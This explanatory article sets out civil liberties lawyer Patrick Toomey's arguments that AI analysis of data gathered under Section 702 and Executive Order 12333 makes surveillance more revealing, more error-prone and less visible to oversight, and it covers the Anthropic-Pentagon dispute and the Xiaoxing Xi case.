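# Patrick Toomey on AI Analysis of Mass Surveillance Data

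## Who Toomey is, and how Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 work

Patrick Toomey is an American civil liberties lawyer and deputy director of the National Security Project at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a non-profit that litigates over constitutional rights. According to his ACLU biography, he works on privacy and surveillance, racial and ethnic discrimination, and new technologies such as artificial intelligence. He studied at Harvard College and Yale Law School, clerked for two federal judges, and worked on criminal defence, regulatory and intellectual property cases at a New York law firm before joining the ACLU. He has since challenged US intelligence agencies' surveillance programmes in court and represented Asian American scientists whom the government wrongly investigated and prosecuted. Just Security, an online journal of national security law that publishes his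 articles, still listed him as deputy director in July 2026.

Toomey's argument about AI starts with the data that intelligence agencies already hold, which includes very large stores of private messages and other records, some of them Americans'. He considered the laws governing this data too weak even before anyone used AI to analyze it, and he argues that AI makes the problem worse in three ways. An AI system can read and connect far more material than human analysts can, so the same data reveals more about a person. It also makes mistakes and can reproduce prejudice, and an agency that relies on it widely will spread both. Because the agencies work in secret, AI also makes it even harder for courts and Congress to find out what they are doing.

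All three points appear in a court brief of 16 March 2026, attached to the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, filed in support of the AI company Anthropic in its dispute with the Department of War. Toomey was one of seven lawyers on the brief, so he took this position as counsel, and the wording is not his alone.

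### Section 702, step by step

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978. Under its original rules, an agency that wants to intercept someone's communications inside the US for intelligence purposes must generally apply to the FISA Court, a panel of eleven federal judges that meets in secret. The agency must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, dropped that requirement for foreigners abroad. The Congressional Research Service briefing *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) uses the word "programmatic" for the resulting system, in which the court approves the rules of a programme and officials choose the targets. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the agencies may continue using it until March 2027.

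The yearly cycle begins when the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the FISA Court a certification, which names a category of foreign intelligence but no individual targets. The court has approved four categories: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drug trade. Each certification comes with rules on whom the agencies may target, how they must handle what they collect ("minimisation") and how they may search it. The judges check these rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

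The court sometimes refuses to approve a certification. In February 2025, it turned down the first one covering drugs because the rules of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA did not spell out the stricter standard for information about Americans, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The court approved an amended version in April.

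Analysts at the NSA and the FBI then pick the targets. They "task" a selector, usually a phone number or an email address, after writing down why they believe its user is a foreigner outside the US who is likely to have, receive or send foreign intelligence. Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's choices afterwards, but no judge approves individual targets. The target doesn't have to be a suspected spy or terrorist, because the legal definition of foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power or territory that relates to the conduct of US foreign affairs.

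ODNI estimated the number of targets at 349,823 in 2025, a fifth more than the 291,824 of 2024. The ACLU and CDT brief, filed a month before the new count came out, put the number at nearly 300,000. ODNI counts each selector as a separate target until an agency links it to another, which raises the total, but a single target can also be a whole organisation. By comparison, the parts of FISA that require an individual court order had about 606 targets in 2025.

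The government gets the messages by serving directives on American communications companies. A company can challenge a directive in the FISA Court, but it risks contempt if it defies a court order to comply. In 2024, Congress extended the law to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants.

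This surveillance also collects Americans' messages. Suppose an engineer in Ohio emails a supplier in Istanbul whose address the NSA is monitoring. The NSA receives the supplier's correspondence, including the engineer's emails. The government calls this incidental collection. *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), a briefing from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, puts the word "incidental" in quotation marks. In their brief, the ACLU and CDT object to the word because it suggests a small accident, whereas they argue that gathering Americans' exchanges with foreigners was one of the purposes of the law. They put the total at hundreds of millions of communications a year, a figure from a 2014 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), the federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on rights.

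ODNI stresses that Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, meaning the gathering of data in quantity without choosing individual targets. This is legally correct, since every interception has to start from a chosen selector. But surveillance of 350,000 targets still produces an enormous archive, and ODNI's yearly figures cover targets and searches, not the number of Americans whose messages are in it.

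The NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center keep the raw data. The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to its own full national security investigations, about 3 per cent of the total in 2025. The minimisation rules limit what the agencies may keep and pass on. In reports they circulate, the agencies normally replace an American's name with a phrase like "a US person", a legal term that covers citizens, permanent residents and most US corporations.

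A search of the archive for information about an American is called a US-person query. Critics call it a backdoor search, because it lets an agency read an American's messages without the warrant it would have needed to intercept them directly. The analyst enters a name, phone number or email address. The search must be reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence, but no judge decides whether it meets that standard. Since 2024, FBI staff must also write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer beforehand. They may no longer search purely for evidence of a crime, except to meet certain legal duties or to avert a threat to life or of serious injury. ODNI defends the practice by arguing that a query collects nothing new and only helps analysts find information in data the government already lawfully holds.

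The FBI's use of such queries has fallen steeply, from 57,094 search terms in the year to November 2023 to 5,518 a year later and 7,413 the year after that. The other three agencies' combined total for searches of message contents rose from 3,755 terms in 2023 to 7,724 in 2025. These figures count distinct search terms rather than people or searches, so a name that analysts look up a hundred times counts once, and a person with ten phone numbers and addresses may count ten times.

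In February 2025, a federal district court held in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that the Constitution requires the government to get a warrant for certain US-person queries unless a recognised exception applies. It was the first court to reach that conclusion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case then returned to the Second Circuit appeals court.

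### Executive Order 12333

Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, has hardly any of these procedures. US agencies rely on it for surveillance, mostly abroad, that no statute governs and no court approves. The president and senior officials set intelligence priorities, and the agencies decide how to meet them under their own internal rules, without yearly certification. The order also allows bulk collection, which Section 702 rules out.

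The best-known examples come from press reports in 2013 and 2014, many based on documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked. The ACLU and CDT list several in their brief. The NSA collected nearly 5 billion records a day on the locations of mobile phones, including some Americans' phones, and nearly 200 million text messages a day. It intercepted data from Google and Yahoo accounts as it travelled between data centres abroad. It also recorded and stored every mobile call in, into and out of at least two countries, including the Bahamas.

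These figures are more than twelve years old. The ACLU and CDT think they are probably a small fraction of the total, since collection has grown over time. That is plausible but hard for outsiders to check, because ODNI's annual report doesn't include the number of targets or searches under the order.

The NSA can collect Americans' data more easily under Executive Order 12333 than under Section 702. Americans whose emails end up in the Section 702 archive have usually been in touch with a foreign target, but bulk collection abroad requires no such contact. The NSA can collect messages between two people in Chicago, even when they write only to each other, if the messages cross a foreign cable or a copy is stored in a foreign data centre.

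A Defense Department manual restricts the intentional collection of Americans' information, but the ACLU and CDT complain that agencies treat information collected in bulk as unintentionally collected, then keep and search it. Executive Order 14086, issued in October 2022, added privacy safeguards for people of every nationality and a complaints procedure for those in qualifying countries. PCLOB reported in September 2025 that the agencies had brought their written policies into line with the order. Written policies don't guarantee compliance, though, and a later president can revoke or rewrite an executive order without Congress's approval.

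| | Section 702 | Executive Order 12333 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The FISA Court approves categories and rules each year; agencies choose the targets | The executive branch alone |
| Where collection happens | Inside the US, with compelled help from companies | Mostly abroad |
| Method | Individual foreign targets | Individual targets or bulk collection |
| How Americans' data gets in | Mainly through contact with a target | Through contact with a target, or because the data travels or sits abroad |
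| Main limits | Statute, court-approved rules, reports to Congress | Presidential orders and agency rules |

### The lapse of June 2026

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date. The renewal of April 2024 ran until 20 April 2026, and Congress then extended the deadline by ten days and again by about six weeks. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Senate had declined to take up a three-year renewal that the House had just passed. Senators also wanted more information before they voted, and the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee pressed the government to publish a classified FISA Court opinion of 17 March, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support for renewal then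 collapsed when President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead ODNI temporarily.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, along with the rest of FISA's Title VII. That included Section 704, which required the government to get a court order before targeting an American overseas in circumstances that would require a warrant at home. Section 704 was one of the few provisions in which Congress had put surveillance abroad under court oversight.

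Collection under Section 702 continued after the statute lapsed. The FISA Court had approved new one-year certifications on 17 March, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favours stricter limits, pointed out that these stay valid until they expire in March 2027, even without the statute. The Congressional Research Service reads the law the same way. Companies must still obey existing directives and are still protected from lawsuits. In 2008, the FISA Court upheld its power to enforce directives under a similar clause in an earlier, expired law. Once the certifications expire, the government will generally need a separate probable-cause order for each target of surveillance inside the US. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

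In November the government asked Congress to restore the law. Its supporters point to how much intelligence it produces. Michigan Public (2026) reported a government figure that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily briefing relies on it. The HPSCI Minority's *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026), from the Democrats on the House intelligence committee, puts the share at 63 per cent of the briefing's articles. Those are good reasons to keep collecting intelligence on foreigners, but they settle little about US-person queries, which are the main thing in dispute.

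The plan was to attach renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, before the newly elected Congress took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported on 18 November that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted it done by then because he expected "a very different 702" from the next Congress. More than 25 civil society groups had written to Congress on 12 November to oppose the plan and ask for a warrant requirement. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, and on 4 December the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) still described it as open. At the start of December 2026, it appears that Section 702 has still not been renewed and that the agencies are still lawfully collecting under it.

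### How AI entered Toomey's work

Toomey had worked on these surveillance powers for years before he turned to AI. In March 2021 the ACLU requested government records on the intelligence agencies' use of AI, and his ACLU biography lists an article from the same month, "The Government is Racing to Deploy AI, But at What Cost to Our Freedom?" In December 2023 he gave the Senate a statement on AI and national security. In April 2024 the ACLU sued for records on the NSA's use of AI, and an article of 25 April among his listed work announced the suit. In March 2026 he returned to the subject in a Guardian article and, as counsel, in the brief with CDT. The brief reached the appeals court the day before the FISA Court approved another year of Section 702.

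## How AI makes the collected data more revealing

An agency can store far more messages and records than its staff could ever look at, and data that nobody looks at reveals very little. Toomey's first argument about AI is that it could change this at every stage of intelligence work, from picking targets to drawing conclusions about a person's life. It's hard to establish how much agencies already use AI this way, because much of the public evidence is old or concerns domestic agencies.

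The ACLU and CDT brief, which Toomey signed as counsel, states that intelligence agencies already use AI to analyze the data they acquire. It cites the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, but the phrase it quotes from that report, "ubiquitous AI integration in each stage of the intelligence cycle", describes a goal. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* (2026), a student note in the Texas Law Review, offers newer evidence of AI use in general. It reports that large language models such as Anthropic's Claude were cleared for classified information after July 2025 and spread quickly through the defence and intelligence agencies, but this does not show which data the models process.

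### Choosing targets and making messages readable

According to the brief, target selection is one of the tasks for which agencies are "seeking to use AI". Software could suggest candidates, such as people who often write to existing targets, for NSA analysts to approve. In Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), Faiza Patel warns that this could greatly increase the number of targets and therefore the incidental collection of Americans' messages. No public evidence connects the rise in targets in 2025 to AI.

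The evidence is stronger for domestic agencies. The ACLU and CDT cite government inventories and press reports as evidence that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration service use AI to find leads and choose people for risk assessments and watchlists. Customs and Border Protection runs a programme that analyzes drivers' journeys and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search.

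After collecting recordings, foreign-language texts and raw internet traffic, an agency has to turn them into something an analyst can use. ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2023) calls this "processing" and defines it as converting information into an intelligible form or organising it, for example with labels or an index, before anyone searches it. The definition is broad enough to cover machine transcription and translation, though ODNI mentions neither.

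The NSA kept its recordings of calls from the Bahamas for 30 days at a time, but no staff could listen to a whole country's conversations. If software transcribed them all, an analyst could search the text of a month of calls. Patel points out that the NSA already had sophisticated search and analysis tools in 2013. In her view, large language models add the ability to interpret slang and allusions, and to combine information from thousands of documents.

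### Searching by meaning

The FISA Court has approved automated tools for Section 702 data at least twice. In 2023 it accepted NSA rules that separate processing from querying. In 2024 it approved a classified CIA system that mines the data as it arrives. When an analyst chooses to use this system for a search, it returns only material related to the search terms.

The published opinions leave out most of the technical detail. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* infers that the tools resemble a search engine with a large language model built in. For each word, an ordinary search engine keeps a list of the documents that contain it. A language model can instead turn each document into a series of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It does the same with the analyst's question and retrieves the documents whose numbers are closest. A search for "money trouble"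 could then find an email about a missed mortgage payment that contains neither word. This is a plausible guess about how the agencies' tools work.

The same note gives a reason to doubt that better searching makes Section 702 data as revealing as Toomey fears. A phone can contain nearly all of someone's private life, whereas the Section 702 archive mostly contains Americans' exchanges with foreign targets. In the earlier example of the engineer in Ohio, the NSA has the emails to the supplier in Istanbul but not the engineer's medical history or weekend movements. AI can extract more information from those emails, but it can't supply details they don't contain. This argument is weaker for bulk collection under Executive Order 12333, which doesn't start from a target. It also fails if an agency combines the emails with other records about the engineer.

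### Attaching names to phone trails

Agencies can buy many of those other records. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from smartphones in the US for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a product that lets users draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow one as it moves elsewhere. Several military agencies, including the NSA, have bought internet traffic records that can reveal which websites a person visits. The ACLU and CDT document these purchases, mostly from official letters and memos.

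There is less evidence about AI analysis of this material. In *Congress must prevent AI surveillance. The Anthropic feud proves it*, Gorski and Toomey (2026) rely on a New York Times report that the Pentagon wanted to use AI to collect and analyze commercial data on Americans in bulk, including locations and web browsing. Toomey wrote this Guardian article with Ashley Gorski, a senior staff attorney at the ACLU who also worked on the brief. The report is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it doesn't show that the analysis took place.

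The main example is a purchased dataset that records the movements of thousands of phones without their owners' names. Suppose one of these phones spends its nights at a house in Columbus and its weekdays at a hospital. Property records and a staff directory might narrow the possible owners to one person. The agency that bought the data can then add that person's browsing records, licence plate sightings and social media posts. If the match is right, the once-anonymous location data now shows where a named person worships, which doctor they see and whom they meet.

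An analyst could do all of this without AI. In 2021 a federal appeals court, ruling on aerial surveillance in Baltimore, observed that a few points of location history are almost always enough to identify someone. An analyst might need days or weeks to build one such profile, but Gorski and Toomey argue that AI could do this for very many people "at the touch of a button."

Agencies also want to know what people think. The State Department uses AI to review social media for what it regards as terrorist sympathies, according to a press report that the ACLU and CDT cite. The FBI and two other agencies bought access to a platform that maps a user's contacts and estimates attitudes and emotions from posts. These tools mainly analyze what people publish, but Gorski and Toomey fear that agencies will draw similar conclusions from location trails and browsing histories, which people never meant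 to publish.

### Human friction

Gorski and Toomey write that AI removes "human friction" from surveillance, making it cheaper, faster and more detailed. The idea is that the effort of spying protects people even where the law doesn't. If it takes a week to identify a phone's owner and reconstruct their habits, an agency has to choose whom to investigate, and it leaves almost everyone else alone. Once the work takes almost no effort, the agency loses that reason for restraint, even though no rule has changed.

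The ACLU and CDT go further in the brief, arguing that AI surveillance can be "orders of magnitude" more comprehensive, detailed and intrusive, and "not merely a degree more efficient". This is literally a claim about quantity, though it comes close to calling AI surveillance a different kind of surveillance. The brief includes no measurements to support it, such as a comparison of analysts working with and without AI.

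But a large enough drop in the effort surveillance takes can matter legally, as the Supreme Court has reasoned before. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police generally need a warrant to obtain seven days of a phone's location records, although officers had always been free to follow a suspect down the street. The ACLU and CDT emphasise the Court's reasoning that the records were detailed, that police could compile them without effort, and that the database covered everyone and included past movements. AI analysis of bulk data has the same features. Listing everyone in the country who attended a certain protest and reads a certain website would once have taken more analysts than any agency employs. The brief is persuasive about such lists even without a measurement, but less so about a single suspect, whom investigators could always study closely.

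### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Gorski and Toomey wrote their article because of a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on the right to "any lawful use".

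Gorski and Toomey object to that phrase because the law permits so much. An agency may consider it lawful to buy Americans' location histories and search them without a court order, so a promise to obey the law doesn't stop the agency from using AI to analyze them. The executive branch also often decides in secret what the law allows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point on 26 February 2026, saying that AI-driven mass surveillance was legal only to the extent that the law hadn't caught up with AI.

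According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, telling all federal agencies to stop using its products and barring defence contractors from doing any business with it.

OpenAI meanwhile reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The contract named FISA and Executive Order 12333 among its limits. Agencies already collect Americans' messages without individual warrants under these authorities, so requiring compliance with them leaves that collection, and AI analysis of it, largely unchanged. After criticism, OpenAI announced at the start of March that it would add language to protect the civil liberties of US citizens and permanent residents. Gorski and Toomey welcomed the change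 but called the new wording "riddled with loopholes", without listing them. They argue more broadly that Americans' privacy shouldn't depend on contracts, which companies and agencies can change at any time and in secret.

Anthropic's own limits also had a gap. In a footnote, the ACLU and CDT cite press reports that the company had not objected to the use of its AI on information collected under FISA, which may include Section 702 data. They write that this raises questions about what Anthropic means by mass domestic surveillance and is another reason for clear rules. Patel explains that the government doesn't regard these programmes as domestic surveillance, because their official targets are foreigners. A ban on mass domestic surveillance could therefore still allow AI analysis of the Section 702 archive, including the Americans' messages in it.

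The courts have disagreed about the government's treatment of Anthropic. In August, the federal court in California ruled against the government, calling the record behind its actions "slim". On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, which the ACLU and CDT had supported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law allowed the government to blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing restrictions.

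According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Whoever wins, the case won't settle whether agencies may run AI on Americans' data, because it is about whether the government may exclude a company.

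### Does it matter if only a machine reads the message?

Many lawyers would object to an earlier step in Toomey's argument. They would say that a program sorting a million emails doesn't judge the people who wrote them or spread what they wrote, so nobody loses any privacy until a person sees the result. Judge Richard Posner argued in 2005 that machines can't invade privacy by themselves, and *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* finds that most legal scholars who have considered the question agree.

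The FISA Court accepted part of this reasoning in 2023. The NSA's rules define processing to include automated actions that identify, curate, label or organise Section 702 data. They exclude actions that show the data to a person, or that use it in an investigation or intelligence analysis without a person seeing it. The court held that such processing is not a query and intrudes far less than human review, because the organised data goes unused until someone retrieves it. It also thought processing could protect privacy. For instance, one classified NSA system automatically produces smaller datasets that are less likely to contain Americans' information.

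But the judges didn't accept that machines are always harmless. They gave the example of an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list without any human involvement, leaving them stuck at the airport even though nobody has read their messages.

The Texas note tries to account for both points with a test it calls "human observability", which is whether an automated system makes protected information observable outside the system. "Observable" covers anything people can perceive or interact with, so the no-fly listing counts. Indexing that stays inside the database needs no extra scrutiny, but a system that delivers information or acts on it does. The note concludes that AI probably can't lawfully run Section 702 searches on its own currently, because each search needs a factual justification beforehand and an AI system would probably have to look at the protected data to write one.

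This rule is sensible for an index that nobody consults, but it does less to answer Toomey, who is largely concerned with what appears on the analyst's screen. It also doesn't account for how much analysis can take place before an analyst sees anything. Suppose a system labelled every sender in the archive by likely political opinion. If a court accepted this as mere labelling, a single approved search could return a finished conclusion that no analyst had to reach. The note concedes that Congress never wrote the exemption for processing into Section 702, and that the exemption could allow intelligence analysis outside the statute's limits.

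Patel identifies another problem, which arises even when a person sees the result. The extra rules for US-person queries apply only when an analyst types in an American's details, and a language model doesn't need those. If an analyst asks who is organising a protest, the model can name someone whose messages never contain the word "protest". The analyst would still need a foreign intelligence purpose for the question, but it might not require the approvals, or be counted in the statistics, that depend on typing in an American's name.

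She finds similar problems with two other safeguards. When a report replaces an American's name with a label, an analyst who wants the name must normally ask the agency that wrote the report, which records the request. A model that reads several reports together might work out the name from context and leave no record. Agencies must also generally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official decides in writing that it serves an intelligence need. A model could draft thousands of these justifications, far faster than any official could seriously consider them. For data collected under Executive Order 12333, the FBI has no specific rules on searching for Americans.

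Patel, not Toomey, makes these arguments, and they are predictions. She gives no example of an agency evading the rules in this way, and whatever the FISA Court has decided about language models remains largely classified. Good software could even help by recording every American named in an answer, but someone would have to require agencies to set it up that way. Patel wants Congress to make agencies show that their rules on deletion, masking and searching still work when they use these models.

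### The remedy Toomey and Gorski propose

Gorski and Toomey ask Congress to start with the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The bill addresses a gap in the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts how agencies can demand certain records from phone and internet companies but doesn't cover data brokers. An agency that would need a court order to get a record from a phone company may therefore be able to buy similar information from a broker.

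The government has several arguments for its right to buy data. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers *Carpenter* a narrow decision that doesn't address purchases or national security. ODNI has suggested that intelligence work may qualify for an exception to the usual warrant rule, and that a seller can consent to the sale without asking the people the data describes. The Pentagon's manual treats information as "publicly available" if the public can buy it. There is also a practical argument that a ban would restrict only American agencies, because brokers would still sell to foreign governments and private companies.

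The legal arguments have some merit, because *Carpenter* concerned records that investigators had demanded from phone companies, not records they had bought. But the comparison with private buyers is limited, since a company can't put anyone on a watchlist or in prison. An ODNI advisory panel acknowledged in 2022 that commercial data increases the government's power and that officials could misuse it to pry into private lives. Under ODNI's later policy, agencies are to limit their collection of sensitive data as far as feasible, but only where this is consistent with their mission. The ACLU and CDT reasonably consider this limit weak.

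The bill would address the phone trails in the Guardian article. It would do much less about the messages that agencies already collect under Section 702 and Executive Order 12333, because agencies don't buy those messages. Protecting them would depend on the second half of the proposal, in which Gorski and Toomey ask for "basic guardrails" on AI. They want Congress to prevent warrantless invasions of privacy and to prohibit uses that threaten free speech and association. They don't explain in the article how a statute would define those uses, or whether an analyst would need a warrant before asking a model about an American.

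The House passed an earlier version of the bill in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it and it expired when that Congress ended. Gorski and Toomey were still calling for the bill in March 2026, and it appears not to have become law since.

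## Errors and bias in automated intelligence analysis

Toomey's first argument, about revealing data, depends on AI reading the data correctly. His second is about what happens when AI misreads it. He made this second argument in the *Statement of Patrick Toomey* (2023), written for a Senate forum on AI and national security, and in an April 2024 article about the NSA, co-written with Shaiba Rather, a fellow at the ACLU.

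### From a wrong guess to an arrest

In a March 2021 article that he wrote alone, Toomey warned that AI systems may make more mistakes about women, people of colour and marginalised groups because of flaws in the data or the algorithms. If border agents spent years questioning mainly Muslim travellers, for example, their records will contain more suspicions about Muslims, and a system that learns from those records may treat ordinary features of Muslim travellers' lives as signs of danger.

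Either fault can make the system flag an innocent person. Toomey told the Senate that the flag may lead to more surveillance and investigation, "under FISA or other authorities", which exposes much of the person's life to the government. Rather and Toomey write that, in the most extreme cases, an intelligence agency could pass a bad tip to the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, and the person could face immigration consequences or a wrongful arrest.

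Both texts describe what may happen, but neither documents a case in which NSA software started this chain of events or gives an error rate for any NSA tool. The inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department evaluated the NSA's use of AI, but Rather and Toomey complained that the government hadn't released even a redacted version of the resulting report.

Toomey doubts that having a person decide what to do with software's suggestions is enough to prevent errors, because people tend to trust a machine's output, a habit psychologists call automation bias. He warns that it can lead investigators or analysts to ignore credible evidence that the machine is wrong. Suppose face recognition software identifies a man as a robber, but he has a receipt showing that he was in another city at the time. A detective may look for reasons to dismiss the receipt, though he would probably have taken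 it seriously without the match.

Toomey's source for this is a New Yorker article about the police, so it is stronger evidence about detectives than about intelligence analysts. Analysts may be better trained to doubt their sources, but they seldom hear from the people they are wrong about, who usually don't know that anyone is reading their messages and so can't offer evidence to correct the mistake.

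### The evidence from borders, social media and policing

Most of Toomey's examples come from outside the NSA. At the border, Homeland Security's Automated Targeting System applies secret rules to biographical and other data to assess whether travellers pose a threat. Its assessments can lead to long detentions, intrusive searches and unexplained visa refusals. The department also uses the system to vet people applying for immigration benefits and to look for people whose citizenship it might revoke.

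Toomey told the Senate that no public data existed on the system's reliability, and that the system may draw on terrorism watchlists, some of which consist mostly or disproportionately of Muslims. This is good evidence that an automated assessment can have serious consequences for a traveller, but it doesn't establish how often the assessments are wrong, or whether they are wrong more often about Muslims, because outsiders don't have the data to work that out.

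Homeland Security has also bought tools that claim to detect the mood of social media posts, find "derogatory" information about people or give them risk scores. It has used at least some of them on US citizens and permanent residents. Jokes, slang and quotations are easy to misread, and the department vets travellers who speak many languages. Toomey cites government reviews that found little or no benefit in monitoring social media. One concluded that the department had not "adequately demonstrated the practical utility of collecting this information". That is a reason to doubt the monitoring as a whole, but the reviews assessed how useful the posts were and didn't measure how accurately AI scores them.

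Wrongful arrests are the best evidence that errors in automated analysis can lead to harm. In a March 2026 brief that Toomey signed as counsel, the ACLU and CDT wrote that at least 12 people in the US are publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested after police relied on face recognition software that picked the wrong person. Toomey's Senate statement adds that the technology disproportionately misidentifies people of colour, women and transgender people, and that it has repeatedly led police to arrest and jail innocent Black people.

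Twelve arrests is a minimum, since it leaves out anyone whose case never became public. Nobody can calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many searches the police ran. Software that compares faces also makes different mistakes from a language model that translates a phone call or summarises a hundred emails, so we can't use the arrests to estimate how often the language model fails.

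Intelligence agencies also want face recognition. The ACLU obtained a 2019 presentation about Janus, a programme run by the intelligence agencies' research arm. Janus aimed to recognise "millions of subjects" from partly hidden faces and from more than half a mile away. That is much harder than recognising a face in a clear photograph, though the presentation describes a research goal, not a tool in use.

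### Why a small error rate can still mean many errors

Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes if it searches a huge population for something rare. As an invented example that doesn't come from Toomey, suppose an agency screens 100 million people, of whom 1,000 are real threats. Its system detects 99 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 990 real threats and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct.

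The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and on how many people the agency screens:

| People screened | Real threats among them | False-alarm rate | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | about 100,000 | about 1% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 0.001% | 990 | about 1,000 | about 50% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | about 99 | about 91% |

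The first and last rows describe the same system, but in the last row the agency uses it on a much smaller group that it already has good reason to suspect. The danger is therefore much greater when an agency runs AI over everyone in a bulk dataset than when an analyst uses it to sort the messages of a few well-chosen targets.

Unequal error rates make this worse for some groups. Suppose 10 million of the 100 million people belong to a minority, and the false-alarm rate is 0.3 per cent for them and 0.1 per cent for everyone else. The system would wrongly flag 30,000 people in the minority and 90,000 others, so a tenth of the population would account for a quarter of the false alarms.

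The system in the first row is arguably still useful, because about one in a hundred of the people it flags is a threat, compared with one in 100,000 people before screening. An agency that treated each flag as a weak lead and checked it carefully would save an enormous amount of work. But checking a flag may mean reading someone's private messages, and then 100,000 innocent people would lose their privacy even if the analysts cleared them all. If automation bias leads the analysts to accept one false flag in ten, they will wrongly confirm about 10,000 people as threats, ten times the number of real threats.

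### The case of Xiaoxing Xi

Xiaoxing Xi, a Chinese American physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia and one of Toomey's clients, has experienced the harm that misreading intercepted messages can cause. According to the ACLU's *Xi v. United States*, FBI agents burst into his home with guns drawn in May 2015 and led him away in handcuffs while his wife and daughters watched. Prosecutors used his emails as evidence to accuse him of giving colleagues in China information about a "pocket heater", a superconductor device that he had agreed to keep confidential.

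The emails were about a different superconductor technology, which had been public for years. Prosecutors dropped the charges that September. By then, Xi had lost his position as interim head of the physics department and his access to his laboratory and graduate students, and he had large legal bills.

Xi sued in May 2017, and Toomey joined his legal team that October. The ACLU says the government spied on Xi using FISA court orders. His complaint alleges that it also collected his communications without a court order, under Section 702 and Executive Order 12333. If that is right, his case is an example of how messages an agency gathers for foreign intelligence can end up in the prosecution of an American. No court has ruled that either programme supplied the emails.

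The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Xi v. Haugen* records that the trial court dismissed most of the suit in 2021. In May 2023, an appeals court revived the family's claims for damages against the government because the family had plausibly alleged a Fourth Amendment violation. It upheld the dismissal of the claims against the lead FBI agent and found that the ethnic discrimination claims had too little support to proceed. The trial judge set new deadlines in April 2026, and the case was still open at the start of June.

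Nothing public suggests that AI had any part in the investigation. The known error was human, and Xi's lawyers allege that agents made false statements knowingly or recklessly. More accurate AI wouldn't help much against an agent who misrepresents the evidence. Toomey doesn't mention Xi in his Senate statement, and the case is better evidence of the harm a mistaken investigation can cause than of what triggers one.

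### Could AI make fewer mistakes than people?

Xi's case also supports the view that AI could prevent some errors. The agents were apparently unable or unwilling to tell one superconductor technology from another, and a good language model, asked to compare the emails with a description of the pocket heater, might have detected the difference in seconds. Human analysts get tired, misread languages they half know and have their own prejudices. Toomey acknowledged in 2021 that AI may speed up some tasks and improve human judgement in others.

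AI could also help agencies follow the rules. Rather and Toomey mention that the NSA uses AI to monitor its own analysts as they work. They give no details, but such software could check every search an analyst makes, while a human reviewer might only have time to check a sample.

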